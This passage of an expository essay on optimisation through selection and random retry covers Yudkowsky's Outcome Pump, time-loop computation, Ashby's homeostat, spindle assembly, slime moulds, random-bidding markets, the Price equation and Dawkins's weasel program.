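| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 34,800 years | 0.09% |

The machine almost always gets a 20-bit outcome, but it gets a 30-bit outcome about half the time and a 40-bit outcome only about once in a thousand. The limit is roughly the improbability of a breakdown, measured in bits, and a one-in-a-billion breakdown is a 30-bit event. Making the machine ten times more reliable raises the limit by only 3.3 bits.

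This would look strange to the user, because a machine that should fail about once in 32 years of one-second runs would break nearly every time you made a 40-bit wish. The roboticist Hans Moravec (1991) expected something similar of any time machine. In *Time Travel and Computing*, he wrote that if you tried to prevent your own birth, some odd coincidence would always stop you, perhaps an accident that disabled the machine.

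If the sensor instead wrongly registers success, the machine stops and leaves you with an ordinary failure. The arithmetic is the same, with the chance of a false reading in place of e. One commenter on Yudkowsky's post recalled a story about a chemical that has to end up soaked with water. You promise to pour water on it if you like how things turn out. But a hurricane would also soak it, so if the result you want is less likely than a hurricane, you should expect the hurricane. Another commenter identified the source as Isaac Asimov's stories about thiotimoline.

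A third commenter suggested running two or three machines together, each of which resets if another fails. If three machines each broke independently once in a billion runs, all three would fail in the same run only once in 10²⁷ runs, which would raise the ceiling to about 90 bits. But accidents that destroy all three at once are much more common than that. The commenter wondered whether ten pumps spread around the world would invite an asteroid. They wouldn't attract one, but if a planet-wide disaster were the most likely way for the resetting to stop, someone who made an impossible wish would see one.

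### The burning building

Yudkowsky's best-known use of the Outcome Pump is a story in which your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, you are in a wheelchair, and nobody is near enough to hear you shout. The Outcome Pump in your pocket doesn't understand English, but it has 3D scanners and can match patterns, so you hold up a photo of your mother's head and shoulders and have it pick out the rest of her body. You then define the future function by her distance from the centre of the building, so that the further away she gets, the lower the chance of a reset.

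For a moment nothing happens, and you look round for a fire engine. Then the gas main explodes, and the blast throws your mother's broken body into the air, away from the centre of the building. The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and pressing it makes a reset almost certain. You reach for it, but a burning beam falls on you first.

So you try again with a condition that rules out explosions. This time your mother falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

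The machine accepts outcomes that pass its test, so the result is a typical example of those outcomes, weighted by how likely the machine is to accept each one. Nothing in it chose these deaths. The test used distance from the building as a stand-in for what you wanted, and a dead body can also be far from the building. The Regret Button fails for a similar reason. It removes the futures in which you are horrified and able to press it, so once the building has exploded, nearly all the remaining futures are ones in which you are horrified but can't press it.

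Whether an explosion is the typical result depends on how steeply the chance of accepting a run rises with distance. Yudkowsky gives no numbers, so the ones here are invented. Without the pump, your mother stays inside, about 5 metres from the centre, in 99% of runs. In 1% somebody gets her out to a distance of 20 metres, and in one run in a million an explosion throws her 200 metres. If acceptance is proportional to distance, she still stays inside 96% of the time. If it rises with the fourth power of distance, explosion and rescue are equally likely, and with the fifth power, she is in an explosion 90% of the time. With these numbers, rescue is the most likely result only in a narrow range of settings.

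A plain condition works much better. If the pump accepts any future in which she is at least 15 metres away and resets all the others, a rescue is 10,000 times as likely as an explosion. The pump would need about a hundred runs.

### Is the machine a hostile genie?

Yudkowsky divides genies into three kinds: those you can safely tell to do what you should wish for, those that aren't very powerful or intelligent, and those for which "no wish is safe". He puts the Outcome Pump in the third group. One commenter disagreed, arguing that only a wish that is very unlikely to come true without the pump should be dangerous, because people are rescued from burning buildings far more often than explosions hurl them out. If you insist that your mother be more than 100 metres away in five seconds, no firefighter can do it, and you may well get an explosion. If you allow 20 minutes, she will probably be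 rescued. The commenter compared the pump to a quantilizer, a proposed AI that picks at random from the better part of a range of ordinary actions instead of looking for the best one.

Another commenter disagreed at first, because the post quotes the Open-Source Wish Project, whose members try to word wishes so that a malicious genie can't twist them. A third pointed out that the pump can't be malicious. It reruns events until one passes, and the claim that this is as bad as having an enemy could turn out to be false.

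The second commenter accepted this but had a better objection. The baseline is whatever physics would produce if you ran the same few minutes again, not your own idea of what usually happens in fires. Over a few minutes, the world may be very nearly deterministic. If the fire engines are all parked across town when you press the button, they may still be there in almost every rerun, and the pump would have to rely on extremely rare fluctuations. The commenter guessed that the result would be whatever takes the least movement of matter, and that a small amount of heat in the right place might set off an explosion.

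The commenter replied that small changes could more easily corrupt the pump's sensor or alter brain activity, so that the firefighters decide to set off early or your mother decides to jump. If the machine draws its futures from such an odd source, the commenter added, the problem is the machine, not the wish. The response was that physics is itself an odd source.

Both sides accept that an outcome's new odds are its old odds times the chance that the machine accepts it, but they disagree about the old odds. The critic is right about likely outcomes. If a tenth of all reruns would end in a rescue, the pump will deliver one, and it is no more likely to kill your mother than an ordinary rescue would be. A hostile genie would still pick the worst acceptable future. But when an outcome needs 40 or 50 bits of luck, nobody has any experience of what usually happens in the runs where it occurs,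 so even a machine that isn't hostile can produce a horrible surprise.

Several readers suggested that the pump should reset unless you typed in a long password to show you were satisfied. This replaces a measurement of distance with your own opinion, which reflects far more of what you care about. But other events could also make you type the password, and one reader mentioned an odd sort of stroke and somebody holding a gun to your head. The method works as long as your being satisfied is much more likely than these events.

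### What the story was meant to show

Yudkowsky concluded that no wish is safe unless it contains the whole of human morality. You want your mother alive, but also unhurt, not traumatised and still in touch with the people she knows. You would accept the death of the family dog to save her, though you would rather avoid it. Each time you patch the wish, you write down another judgement you would have made without thinking.

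In May 2024 he added a note to the top of the post because people were using it as proof that he and his institute had expected superintelligent machines to have trouble understanding human values. He called that reading false and said the example isn't about an AI. The post is about the algorithmic complexity of human values, meaning the length of the shortest full description of them. The Outcome Pump illustrates this because it has no knowledge built in, so you have to put everything you care about into the future function.

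In a later comment, Yudkowsky put the amount of information at more than a hundred bits and less than a billion, and used 13,333 as a stand-in. He wrote that a very capable AI would know all of this about people, but that the information would also have to get into what the AI steers towards. Matthew Barnett, who had earlier criticised related claims, replied that he had never accused Yudkowsky of the mistake described in the note. His point was that language models had made it easier to write down a usable standard for good and bad outcomes. Yudkowsky answered that having such a standard wouldn't change how much information has to go in.

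The 13,333 bits in this argument measure the length of a description, while the bits used to measure steering reflect how unlikely an outcome is. "My mother is safe and well, and nothing else I care about has gone wrong" might take a book to spell out, but on most days it is true without any help, so a reset machine with the whole book as its test might need only a few runs. The machine can need a quadrillion runs to fulfil a short wish such as "this coin lands heads 50 times in a row".

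### Loops that have to be consistent

Physicists and computer scientists have worked out what a hypothetical time machine could do under various rules. Most of them start by denying that anyone could reset the past. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Time Travel and Modern Physics*, a standard response is that the past logically can't change, so any attempt to change it must fail. If so, a time machine can't try again, but it can still rule out some outcomes.

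Moravec imagined a circuit component with a negative delay, which outputs a signal slightly before receiving it. Connecting it in a loop with an inverter, which turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, creates a small version of the grandfather paradox, in which a time traveller prevents his own birth. A 1 comes back as a 0, so the signal would have to be both at once. Moravec thought the result would depend on how the circuit represents its signals. If 0 and 1 are light waves exactly out of step, they cancel and the circuit carries no light. If they are two directions of polarisation, the circuit can settle into an equal mixture of both.

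He then replaced the inverter with a box that tests answers. To find a salesman's route through many cities that is shorter than some limit, the box measures the route it receives. It passes the route on unchanged if it is short enough, and otherwise outputs the next route on the list. A route that is too long would come back as a different route, which is a contradiction. The only consistent history is one in which a short enough route appears at the input, "by an extraordinary coincidence", as soon as you turn the machine on. The machine does the same job as a reset machine, but with no failed runs.

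In the same year the physicist David Deutsch gave a general rule for such loops in quantum theory: whatever travels round the loop must leave it in the same state as it entered. The state includes probabilities, so neither 0 nor 1 has to be consistent on its own. The inverter swaps the probabilities of 0 and 1, so both must be one half, and the paradox goes away. Deutsch showed that at least one consistent state always exists. His rule assumes that quantum mechanics still holds in this form near the loop, and that a consistent state arises by itself.

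Deutsch's rule makes Moravec's search box work. Each pass moves probability from wrong routes to the next ones on the list, and probability that reaches a right route stays there, so the odds can stay the same from one pass to the next only if the wrong routes have no probability left. Small errors would spoil this, as breakdowns spoil the reset machine. If one route in 2³⁰ is right and the loop scrambles its contents once in a billion passes, the stable state gives a wrong answer more than a third of the time.

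Scott Aaronson and John Watrous proved in 2009 that a computer with Deutsch's loops could quickly solve exactly the problems in the class called PSPACE, which are those an ordinary computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. To do this, the circuit carries out one step of a long computation and sends the contents of the memory round the loop, along with one extra bit for the answer. When the computation finishes, the circuit writes the answer into the extra bit and starts again. A wrong answer bit can't last, because the next finish corrects it. In the stable state, every step of the computation is equally likely and the answer bit is always right, so you can read it straight away.

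Ordinary and quantum computers are equally powerful with such a loop. This theorem assumes that the loop is wide enough to hold the whole memory, makes no errors, and reaches the stable state instantly.

### Keeping only the runs that worked

Seth Lloyd and colleagues proposed a different rule, which is much closer to the Outcome Pump. They treated a time loop as a process that keeps only the histories in which the end of the loop matches its start, then rescales their odds. Physicists call this postselection. Suppose a time traveller tries to shoot their grandfather with a gun that works 999 times in 1,000. Under Deutsch's rule, the grandfather ends up in an even mixture of alive and dead. Under postselection, the gun always misfires, because only a misfire leaves a consistent history.

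Aaronson had already worked out in 2005 which problems a quantum computer could solve quickly with postselection. He assumed that the computer could discard every run in which a chosen bit didn't come out as 1, without adding to its running time. The remaining runs could be extremely rare, as long as they were possible. The computer could then quickly solve exactly the problems in a class called PP. These are the yes-or-no questions that you could settle by knowing whether more than half of a fast random program's possible runs output yes, even if the majority is tiny. PSPACE includes all of PP, so Deutsch's loops are at least as powerful as postselection.

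The salesman's problem also belongs to PP, and an ordinary computer with postselection could solve it. It would guess a route at random and keep only the runs in which the route is short enough. If no such route exists, there would be no runs to keep. You can fix this by letting the program give up, with a probability about a thousand times smaller than that of guessing any one route, and keeping those runs as well. If a good route exists, you will almost certainly see one, so if the program gives up, there almost certainly isn't one. A reset machine with a known breakdown rate could be used in the same way, with a breakdown taking the place of giving up.

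Lloyd and colleagues also tested their rule in 2011, without any time travel. Each photon carried two quantum bits, one in its polarisation and one in its path. An optical element acted as the gun, which could flip a bit and so "kill" the photon's earlier self. The experimenters measured each photon and kept only the runs in which the two bits matched as a time loop would require. In those runs, the gun had failed to flip the bit.

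The experiment can confirm how the kept runs behave, which ordinary quantum mechanics already predicts, but it can't show whether a real time loop would follow the same rule. It also requires the repeated attempts that Aaronson's theorem leaves out. The more reliable the gun, the fewer photons pass the test, and a k-bit outcome takes about 2ᵏ attempts. The experimenters had to run and discard every failed attempt, whereas the Outcome Pump's user never sees the failures.

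## Random retry and local rules in machines, cells and markets

Outside thought experiments, failed tries use up time, energy or material and cannot be undone. A k-bit outcome still takes about 2ᵏ tries, so blind search quickly becomes impractical as k grows.

Wentworth uses hiring as an example in *Selection Has A Quality Ceiling* (2021). Even an employer who tested everyone alive could select for only about 34 bits, and finding a one-in-a-million expert in developmental biology uses 20 of those. Training scales better, where it works at all, because the time needed to teach two unrelated skills is the sum of the times for each, while the number of people to test to find someone with both is the product of the numbers for each.

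### The best of n tries

A score in bits measures how rare a result is, not how large. If the quantity follows a normal distribution (a bell curve), you can work out both. Suppose a machine cuts rods with an average length of 100 cm and a standard deviation of 1 cm, and you keep the longest of n rods. Let L be the length that each rod has a 1-in-n chance of exceeding. The chance that all n rods fall short of L is (1 − 1/n)ⁿ, or about 37% when n is large, so at least one rod exceeds L about 63% of the time. As *The power of selection* (2022) puts it, the best of a million tries is roughly one-in-a-million big.

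| Tries | Rarity of the best | Average best, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.3 bits | 1.5 |
| 100 | 6.6 bits | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 10 bits | 3.2 |
| 1 million | 20 bits | 4.9 |
| 1 billion | 30 bits | 6.1 |

*Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the averages for 10 and 100 tries, and a formula in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the one for 1,000. The last two come from *Sharp Fixed n Bounds and Asymptotic Expansions* (DasGupta, Lahiri and Stoyanov, 2014). The longest of a thousand rods is about 103.2 cm and the longest of a million about 104.9 cm, so using a thousand times as much steel adds less than 2 cm, and the next thousandfold increase adds even less.

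These figures depend on the far end of the bell curve, where real quantities often stop following it. *Forecasting extreme outcomes* gives the example of human height, which follows the curve only within two or three standard deviations of the average. The tallest people are taller than the curve predicts.

You can do much better if the total is a sum of parts that you can choose independently. Say a rod consists of 23 segments whose lengths vary independently and by the same amount. The longest of 100 whole rods is about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If you pick the longest of 100 for each segment and join them, the gain is √23 times as large, or about 12 standard deviations, which chance would almost never produce in a whole rod.

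### Ashby's homeostat

In 1948 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby finished the homeostat, a machine that adapted by random retry. He described it in *Design for a Brain* (1952). It had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet on top. The position of each magnet determined the current that its unit sent to the other three. Those currents turned the other magnets, which changed the currents they sent back. Depending on how the connections were set, the magnets either moved to the centre and returned there when pushed, or swung away faster and faster.

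Each unit had a stepping switch with 25 positions, so the four switches together had 25⁴, or 390,625, combinations. Ashby took the electrical values at these positions from a published table of random numbers. When a unit's magnet swung about 45 degrees from the centre, a relay closed and the unit's switch moved to its next position. The switch kept moving every two or three seconds until the magnet came back.

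In one demonstration, Ashby connected a single unit to itself and then reversed the connection by hand. The magnet swung away from its central position, the switch moved once, and the new setting happened to be stable. When he reversed the connection again, three settings failed before the fourth was stable. He compared this with an ordinary automatic pilot. If you connect one to an aeroplane's ailerons the wrong way round, it will make every roll worse until the plane crashes. A homeostat in its place would also make the roll worse at first, but would then change its settings until one of them levelled the plane.

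The machine also adapted to a problem Ashby thought of only after building it. He joined two of the magnets with a light glass fibre so they had to move together, which made the system unstable. The switches moved until they reached a stable setting. When he removed the fibre, the system became unstable again, because the new setting was stable only with the fibre in place.

The search itself steers outcomes only weakly. If one setting in four is stable, finding one takes four tries on average and amounts to two bits of optimisation. But a stable setting keeps correcting disturbances for as long as it lasts, so the machine benefits a lot from a successful search.

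Ashby described the homeostat's failures at length. He wanted to copy the living brain, so he counted it in the machine's favour if it failed where animals fail. For example, the relay gives no protection against sudden dangers. If the magnets released a powerful spring on reaching a particular position, the spring would drag them away from the centre, but nothing would change as they approached that position. Animals are similarly helpless against a poison with no taste. Timing also matters, because a switch that moves too soon abandons a good setting before it can work, and one that moves too late lets a bad setting do damage.

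Other failures set the machine apart from animals. It has no partial success, whereas a puppy gets steadier on its legs day by day. It also loses earlier adaptations, so if it adapts to one environment and then another, it has to start from nothing when it returns to the first.

The most serious problem with random retry is how long it can take. Suppose that each setting has a one-in-ten chance of being stable in any given environment, independently of the others, and that finding a setting for one environment takes a second on average. Finding a setting that works in three environments would then take 100 seconds, and finding one that works in 20 would take 3.2 billion centuries. For an animal, Ashby wrote, "success at the millionth trial is equivalent to failure". The homeostat has fewer than 400,000 settings, so it would probably have none that worked in even six environments, since only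 one setting in a million would. Ashby's remedy was to divide the system into parts that could each find a stable setting and keep it.

He thought that living things adapted in much the same way, and his first example was *Stentor*, a single-celled pond animal that lives in a tube, attached by its foot. The biologist Herbert Jennings let a cloud of red carmine particles drift onto one. It bent to the side. When the particles kept coming, it briefly reversed the beating of its hairs to drive them off, then contracted into its tube, and finally broke loose and swam away. Jennings wrote that such changes go on until one of them brings relief, if any can. But *Stentor* usually tries its reactions in the same order, and the early ones are much less disruptive than the late ones, since an animal shut in its tube can't feed. The homeostat tries its settings in no useful order, so *Stentor*'s method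 seems better than random retry.

### How a dividing cell finds its chromosomes

Before an animal cell divides, it has to connect its chromosomes to the two poles of the spindle, the structure that pulls the copies apart. The connections are microtubules, thin protein tubes that grow mainly from a centrosome at each pole and attach to a chromosome at a sticky cluster of proteins called a kinetochore. In 1986 Marc Kirschner and Tim Mitchison proposed that microtubules find kinetochores by chance. Each one grows in an arbitrary direction until it either sticks to a kinetochore or collapses, and then others grow in new directions. This is random retry, because nothing records which directions have failed.

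*Swinging a sword* (Pavin and Tolić-Nørrelykke, 2014) reviews attempts to calculate how long this would take. Timothy Holy and Stanislas Leibler found that the time depends strongly on distance. At a typical distance of 10 micrometres (a hundredth of a millimetre), catching a single kinetochore takes tens of minutes. Catching them all takes longer, but not in proportion to their number, because the cell searches for all of them at once. If captures are independent and each is equally likely at any moment, the average wait for the last of 46 is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/46, or about 4.4, times the average wait for one.

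A purely random search would take roughly 100 minutes in a human cell with 46 chromosomes, but real human cells take about 20. Roy Wollman and colleagues made this comparison in 2005 and concluded that something must speed up the search. A later review, *Polar Chromosomes*, puts the gap at "several orders of magnitude" instead of a factor of five. The estimate depends on what the modellers assume about the cell, but chance alone is too slow on either figure.

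Wollman and colleagues proposed that a chemical gradient biases the microtubules' search for chromosomes. A protein bound to the chromosomes switches another protein, Ran, into its active form, Ran-GTP. Ran-GTP gradually becomes inactive as it drifts outwards, so it is most concentrated near the chromosomes. It makes microtubules less likely to start shrinking and more likely to resume growing if they do. A microtubule that happens to grow towards a chromosome therefore tends to keep growing, while one that grows into a part of the cell without chromosomes soon collapses. In their model, this speeds up the search considerably. The gradient changes how long each try lasts according to where the microtubule has reached, and nothing in the cell has to predict where the chromosomes are.

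Biologists have since found several other things that help microtubules capture kinetochores. Microtubules also start growing at the chromosomes, at the kinetochores and along the sides of existing microtubules. In fission yeast they swing around the spindle pole, so they can catch a kinetochore anywhere along their length instead of only at the tip. The swinging is random and probably comes from the jostling of molecules, since it doesn't need the cell's usual chemical fuel. *Paired arrangement of kinetochores together with microtubule pivoting and dynamics* tested its contribution in a simulation of yeast cells. With both the swinging and the drifting of the kinetochores turned off, capture took about 2.75 times as long. Turning off only one of them caused a smaller delay. More random movement can therefore speed up a random search if it sweeps a line through the cell instead of a point.

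The original proposal also describes only one of the ways to build a spindle. According to *The RanGTP Pathway*, animal cells that have lost their centrosomes in experiments still assemble a working spindle. These cells must rely on microtubules that start elsewhere, including beside the chromosomes, because they have no centrosomes to send microtubules out in search of chromosomes.

### The slime mould's maze and railway

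*Physarum polycephalum* is a yellow slime mould, a single cell with millions of nuclei that can spread over 900 square centimetres. It has no nervous system. Its body is a network of tubes through which fluid pulses back and forth every few minutes. *Thoughts from the forest floor* (Reid, 2023) reviews what it can do.

In 2000 Toshiyuki Nakagaki and colleagues let a slime mould fill a small maze and put food at two points connected by four routes. The cell withdrew from the dead ends and then from the longer routes, until a single tube remained along the shortest one.

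The rule behind this applies to each tube separately. As *PhysarumSpreader* explains, a shorter tube carries more flow, more flow makes a tube wider, and a wider tube offers less resistance and so carries still more. Tubes with little flow shrink. In a simplified example, two tubes connect the same two points, one twice as long as the other, and each round leaves every tube with a capacity proportional to the flow it has just carried. They start with equal capacities, so the short one carries twice the flow. After one round it has twice the capacity and carries four times the flow. After ten rounds it has 1,024 times the capacity. If the longer tube is only 10% longer, the capacity ratio after ten rounds is 2.6, so the shorter of two nearly equal routes takes much longer to dominate.

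The slime mould first has to fill the whole maze with its body, so it starts with all the routes at once. The flow then eliminates the worse ones. No part of the cell compares the routes, and hardly any of this process is random.

Atsushi Tero, Nakagaki and colleagues set a harder problem in 2010. They placed food on a plate at positions matching railway stations in the Tokyo area, and the slime mould connected them in about 26 hours. Its networks were comparable to the real railway in total length, efficiency and ability to withstand a broken link. The team then built a mathematical model of the process, with settings that adjust the balance between these qualities. The result is impressive, but the experimenters chose where to put the food, and any short network joining the same points would probably look something like the railway.

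The rule works less well in a bigger maze. Reid and Madeleine Beekman used one based on the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, with more than 32,000 possible routes. *Current-reinforced random walks for constructing transport networks* shows a slime mould that solved such a maze, leaving only the tubes on the shortest path after 12 hours. But Reid reports that this happened only occasionally and the networks were often longer than necessary. The slime moulds did better after the experimenters changed the maze. Many withdrew completely and started again, and the networks they then built always had the minimum length.

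In an experiment by Andrew Adamatzky, a slime mould followed the shortest path to food at the centre of a circular maze. It had only to move towards the stronger scent. The scent could spread only along the corridors, so by the time the slime mould set off, diffusion had already formed a gradient that led along the shortest path.

The slime mould can also use the trail of slime it leaves behind to avoid places it has already covered, which helps it get out of a U-shaped trap with food on the far side. This works in simple mazes too, but not in complicated ones with long dead ends, where the trail makes it slower to turn back and reach the only way out.

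### Is the slime mould thinking?

Nakagaki and colleagues wrote that their maze showed that "cellular materials can show a primitive intelligence". Reid goes further and argues that sensing, memory, decision-making and learning are all forms of cognition, wherever they occur. Brains evolved late, and organisms without them also have to find food and avoid danger, so he thinks reserving the term "cognition" for animals with nerves is a mistake. He defines a decision as the selection of an option based on features the organism can perceive, and deliberately leaves out how the selection happens.

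By that definition the slime mould makes decisions. But the definition doesn't depend on the mechanism, so meeting it doesn't show that the mechanism involves representations, which cognition requires in the narrower sense used here. The widths of the tubes store information about where fluid has flowed, and one study found that tubes near food stay thicker, which Reid counts as memory. But the cell doesn't use this information to work out what would happen if it tried another route. The maze and the railway are therefore good examples of steering without cognition.

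Other experiments are harder to classify. Researchers exposed slime moulds to cold, dry air at regular intervals, such as once an hour, and the moulds slowed down each time. After three such spells, they slowed down again when the fourth was due, even though the air hadn't changed. This looks like a prediction. Reid suggests that the cell may use its own pulsing to keep time, although nobody has tested this. *From representations to servomechanisms to oscillators* similarly traces the slime mould's problem-solving to changes in its rhythms. It is unclear whether a rhythm that happens to match the timing of the cold spells is a very simple model of them or just an oscillation, like a pendulum's swing.

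In another experiment, slime moulds had to choose between two strips with hidden food, much as a gambler chooses between two slot machines. Reid and colleagues compared the moulds' behaviour with ten possible rules. The best match was a fairly simple rule, in which the chance of exploring a strip is proportional to the number of rewards already found there. This rule performs nearly as well as the mathematically best strategy, which is based on expected future rewards, so behaviour that looks like planning can come from counting past rewards.

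Slime moulds gradually learn to stop avoiding a harmless but unpleasant substance if they keep meeting it. When the substance is salt, the "memory" seems to be the salt itself, which the cell absorbs and circulates. But in a later experiment, repeated exposure made slime moulds avoid salt more, so this explanation is still uncertain.

### Traders who bid at random

The good results of a real market could be due to the thinking of its human traders. To test this, Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, replaced the people with programs that chose prices at random and did not learn, remember or try to make a profit. The programs traded in a double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asking prices, and a trade takes place when a bid and an asking price meet.

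One group of programs could name any price. The other had a budget constraint, so a buyer never bid more than the item was worth to it and a seller never asked less than its cost. Gode and Sunder measured allocative efficiency, the total gain from the trades as a share of the largest total gain possible. With the constraint, efficiency rose close to 100%. LiCalzi and colleagues note that human subjects achieve similar efficiency in the same kind of auction.

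The reason is easiest to see with one buyer and one seller. If the item is worth £10 to the buyer and costs the seller £2, random prices within those limits will eventually meet, and the trade will produce the full gain of £8. If the item is worth £2 and costs £10, no permitted prices can meet, so no trade happens. This is the best result, because a trade would lose £8. Without the constraint, the two programs would eventually make that trade.

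With more traders, gains can also be lost because the wrong pairs trade. Suppose there is a second buyer, who values the item at £4, and a second seller, whose cost is £8. The best result is a single trade between the £10 buyer and the £2 seller, for a gain of £8. But if the £10 buyer trades with the £8 seller, and the £4 buyer with the £2 seller, each trade gains only £2, so half the possible gain is lost. The auction makes this less likely because the £10 buyer can outbid the £4 buyer, and the £2 seller can undercut the £8 seller, so the best pair tends to trade first.

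Economists expect markets to be efficient, but they also expect prices to settle near the equilibrium, where supply equals demand. Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten replied to Gode and Sunder in 1997 that random traders produce roughly the right average price only when supply and demand are fairly symmetrical. If many sellers all have costs of £50 and there are only a few buyers, competition should push the price down to £50. But a random seller never asks for less than £50 and nearly always asks for more, so the average price will be too high. Cliff and Bruten's own programs used a simple learning rule that raised or lowered each trader's profit margin in response to recent bids and trades. With this rule, prices moved towards the equilibrium in markets where purely random traders had failed.

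The high price in this example doesn't reduce efficiency, because every buyer still gets an item and the price only determines how buyers and sellers split the gain. Cliff and Bruten's reply therefore doesn't contradict the efficiency result, but it shows that a market of random traders does only part of what a market of people does. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (2009) adds that traders would need more cognitive skill if some of the model's simplifying assumptions were dropped.

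Gode and Sunder attributed the efficiency to the market and called the budget constraint "market discipline". Gjerstad and Shachat (2021), in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, object that the constraint belongs to the traders. No ordinary market stops you from selling something for less than it cost you. People avoid doing so because they don't want to lose money, so the constraint is a small piece of rational behaviour. This is a good objection to the claim that markets can do without rational traders. It matters less to the question of whether steering needs a mind, because a program can obey the constraint by comparing two numbers.

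### Where the steering comes from

Random tries alone only produce outcomes at their baseline rates. The steering comes from the rules around them, which work in two ways.

Some rules only determine when to stop. The homeostat's relay doesn't change the odds of each try, so the length of the search depends on how rare the stable settings are. Other rules improve the odds of each try. The budget constraint rules out every trade that would lose money, and the Ran gradient cuts short the tries that head the wrong way. If the time a cell takes is proportional to its number of tries, the reduction from 100 minutes to 20 equals 2.3 bits, which is the total that the cell's shortcuts add to a purely random search. The slime mould is the extreme case, with so little randomness that nearly all of its steering in the maze comes from the rule about flow.

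A rule that improves the odds has to contain some information about the target. The budget limits contain each trader's costs or values, and the gradient marks where the chromosomes are. The homeostat starts with no such information but gains some as it runs. Paley's argument assumes that a thing cannot contain more design than its maker put in. The introduction to a paper by Ashby (1956) gives his answer, which is that a machine can come to show more design than its designer gave it if it can use information from its own experience. The setting that worked only with the glass fibre is a small example, since Ashby hadn't planned for the fibre when he built the machine.

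Ashby chose the 45-degree limit and connected the relay, and Gode and Sunder wrote the budget constraint into their programs. Natural selection, rather than a designer, produced the rules that form the Ran gradient and the slime mould's tubes.

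## How natural selection accumulates design, and how fast

Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble the rest of the population, and that some variants leave more offspring than others because of how they differ. When all three conditions hold, each generation starts with more of the successful variants than the one before.

If rattlesnakes with louder rattles survive more often but their offspring don't inherit the loudness, the next generation is no louder. If the loudness is inherited but doesn't affect survival, it drifts at random. In *An Alien God*, Yudkowsky uses the rattle to correct the looser idea that "helpful" genes spread. A gene for a rattle that only protected passing hikers would be helpful but would not spread, because the hikers' safety would not affect how many copies of the gene were in the next generation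 of snakes.

### The Price equation

In 1970 George Price published an equation that splits any change in a population's average into a part due to selection and a part due to imperfect copying:

w̄ Δz̄ = cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

- **z** is the value of some trait in a parent, such as its height, and **Δz̄** is the change in the average of that trait from one generation to the next.
- **w** is the parent's fitness, here the number of offspring it leaves, and **w̄** is the average fitness.
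- **cov(w, z)** is the covariance of fitness and the trait: the average of w × z minus the product of the two averages. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring.
- **E(w Δz)** is the copying term. Δz is the difference between a parent and its offspring, and parents with more offspring count for more in the average.

Suppose half the plants in a field are 10 cm tall and leave one offspring each, while the other half are 12 cm tall and leave three. The average height (z) is 11 cm and the average fitness (w) is 2. The average of w × z is (10 + 36)/2 = 23, so the covariance is 23 − 22 = 1. If the offspring are exactly as tall as their parents, the copying term is zero and the average height rises by 1/2 = 0.5 cm. If every offspring is 0.2 cm shorter than its parent, the copying term is −0.4 and the average height rises by (1 − 0.4)/2 = 0.3 cm.

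The Price equation holds for any population of parents and offspring, whatever causes the covariance, so some critics call it a tautology. In *Is information a selectable trait?*, Mirmomeni, Punch and Adami (2014) answer that it becomes informative when you measure each term separately in a real population. They measured the terms for 400 self-copying computer programs and found strong selection on the information a program carried about its environment, but only weak selection on its length. Most mutations damage a trait that selection favours, so the copying term usually has the opposite sign to the covariance. When the two cancel, the trait's average stays the same even though selection is as strong as before.

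If the trait is fitness itself, the covariance becomes the variance of fitness, so selection can raise average fitness only while individuals differ in fitness. Baez (2017) proves a related result in *Information Geometry (Part 16)*, that the variance of a population's fitness equals the square of the rate at which the population gains information.

### A variant with a 1% advantage

Let p be the share of the population that carries a variant with a fitness advantage s. Its share grows according to

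dp/dt = s p (1 − p)

The growth is slow at first because few carriers exist to multiply, and slow at the end because few non-carriers are left to replace. *Natural selection and gene substitution* shows that equations of this form describe the process reasonably well whether the population is growing, shrinking or steady. The solution is simplest when written as the odds of carriers to non-carriers, which grow by about 1% per generation when s = 1%.

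| Share of the population | Generations since 0.1% |
|---|---|
| 1% | 230 |
| 10% | 470 |
| 50% | 690 |
| 90% | 910 |
| 99% | 1,150 |
| 99.9% | 1,380 |

This assumes that the variant is common enough for luck to average out. A new mutation starts as a single copy. If each copy leaves 1.01 copies on average, with the number following a Poisson distribution, the original has a 36% chance of leaving none. Let u be the chance that its line never dies out. The line dies out only if the line of every copy it leaves does, so 1 − u = e^(−1.01u). The positive solution is u ≈ 0.02, so about 98% of new mutations with a 1% advantage disappear.

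In a population with 10,000 copies of a gene, a new variant with no advantage has one chance in 10,000 of eventually replacing all the others by luck. A 1% advantage makes that about 200 times as likely, but the chance is still only about 2%, so most such variants disappear. Repeated mutation makes up for these low odds. If one such variant arises in every generation, one will take hold about every 50 generations.

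### Keeping partial successes

Ashby, who built the homeostat, worked out how much faster a search is when it keeps what it has already got right. In his example, there are 1,000 wheels, each of which shows the letter A on half its spins, and a spin takes a second. If you spin them all together until every wheel shows A at once, you will need about 2¹⁰⁰⁰ spins, or more than 10²⁹³ years. If you spin one wheel until it shows A, then leave it alone and move on to the next, you will need about 2,000 seconds. If you spin all the wheels together but leave alone any that show A, you will finish in about 11 seconds.

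The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins made the same comparison with text in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986). His target was a line from *Hamlet*, "Methinks it is like a weasel", which has 28 characters including spaces. Each character can be any of 27 symbols, so there are 27²⁸, or about 1.2 × 10⁴⁰, strings of that length. A computer that guessed a billion new strings a second would need about 4 × 10²³ years to try them all. The line scores 133 bits, far more than a reset machine could reach before breaking down.

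Dawkins's program started with a random string instead. It made many copies, with a small chance of an error in each character, picked the copy most like the target and bred the next generation from that. Dembski and Marks, in *Evolutionary Informatics*, report that one run took 43 generations and compare this with the 10⁴⁰ guesses. The comparison slightly overstates the program's advantage, because each generation contains many strings, but even with 100 copies per generation, 43 generations would produce only 4,300 strings.

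The copying has to be accurate for this to work. Near the end, the best string has 27 of its 28 characters right. If each character has a 5% chance of changing, about a quarter of the copies keep all 27. If each had a 50% chance, only one copy in 134 million would.

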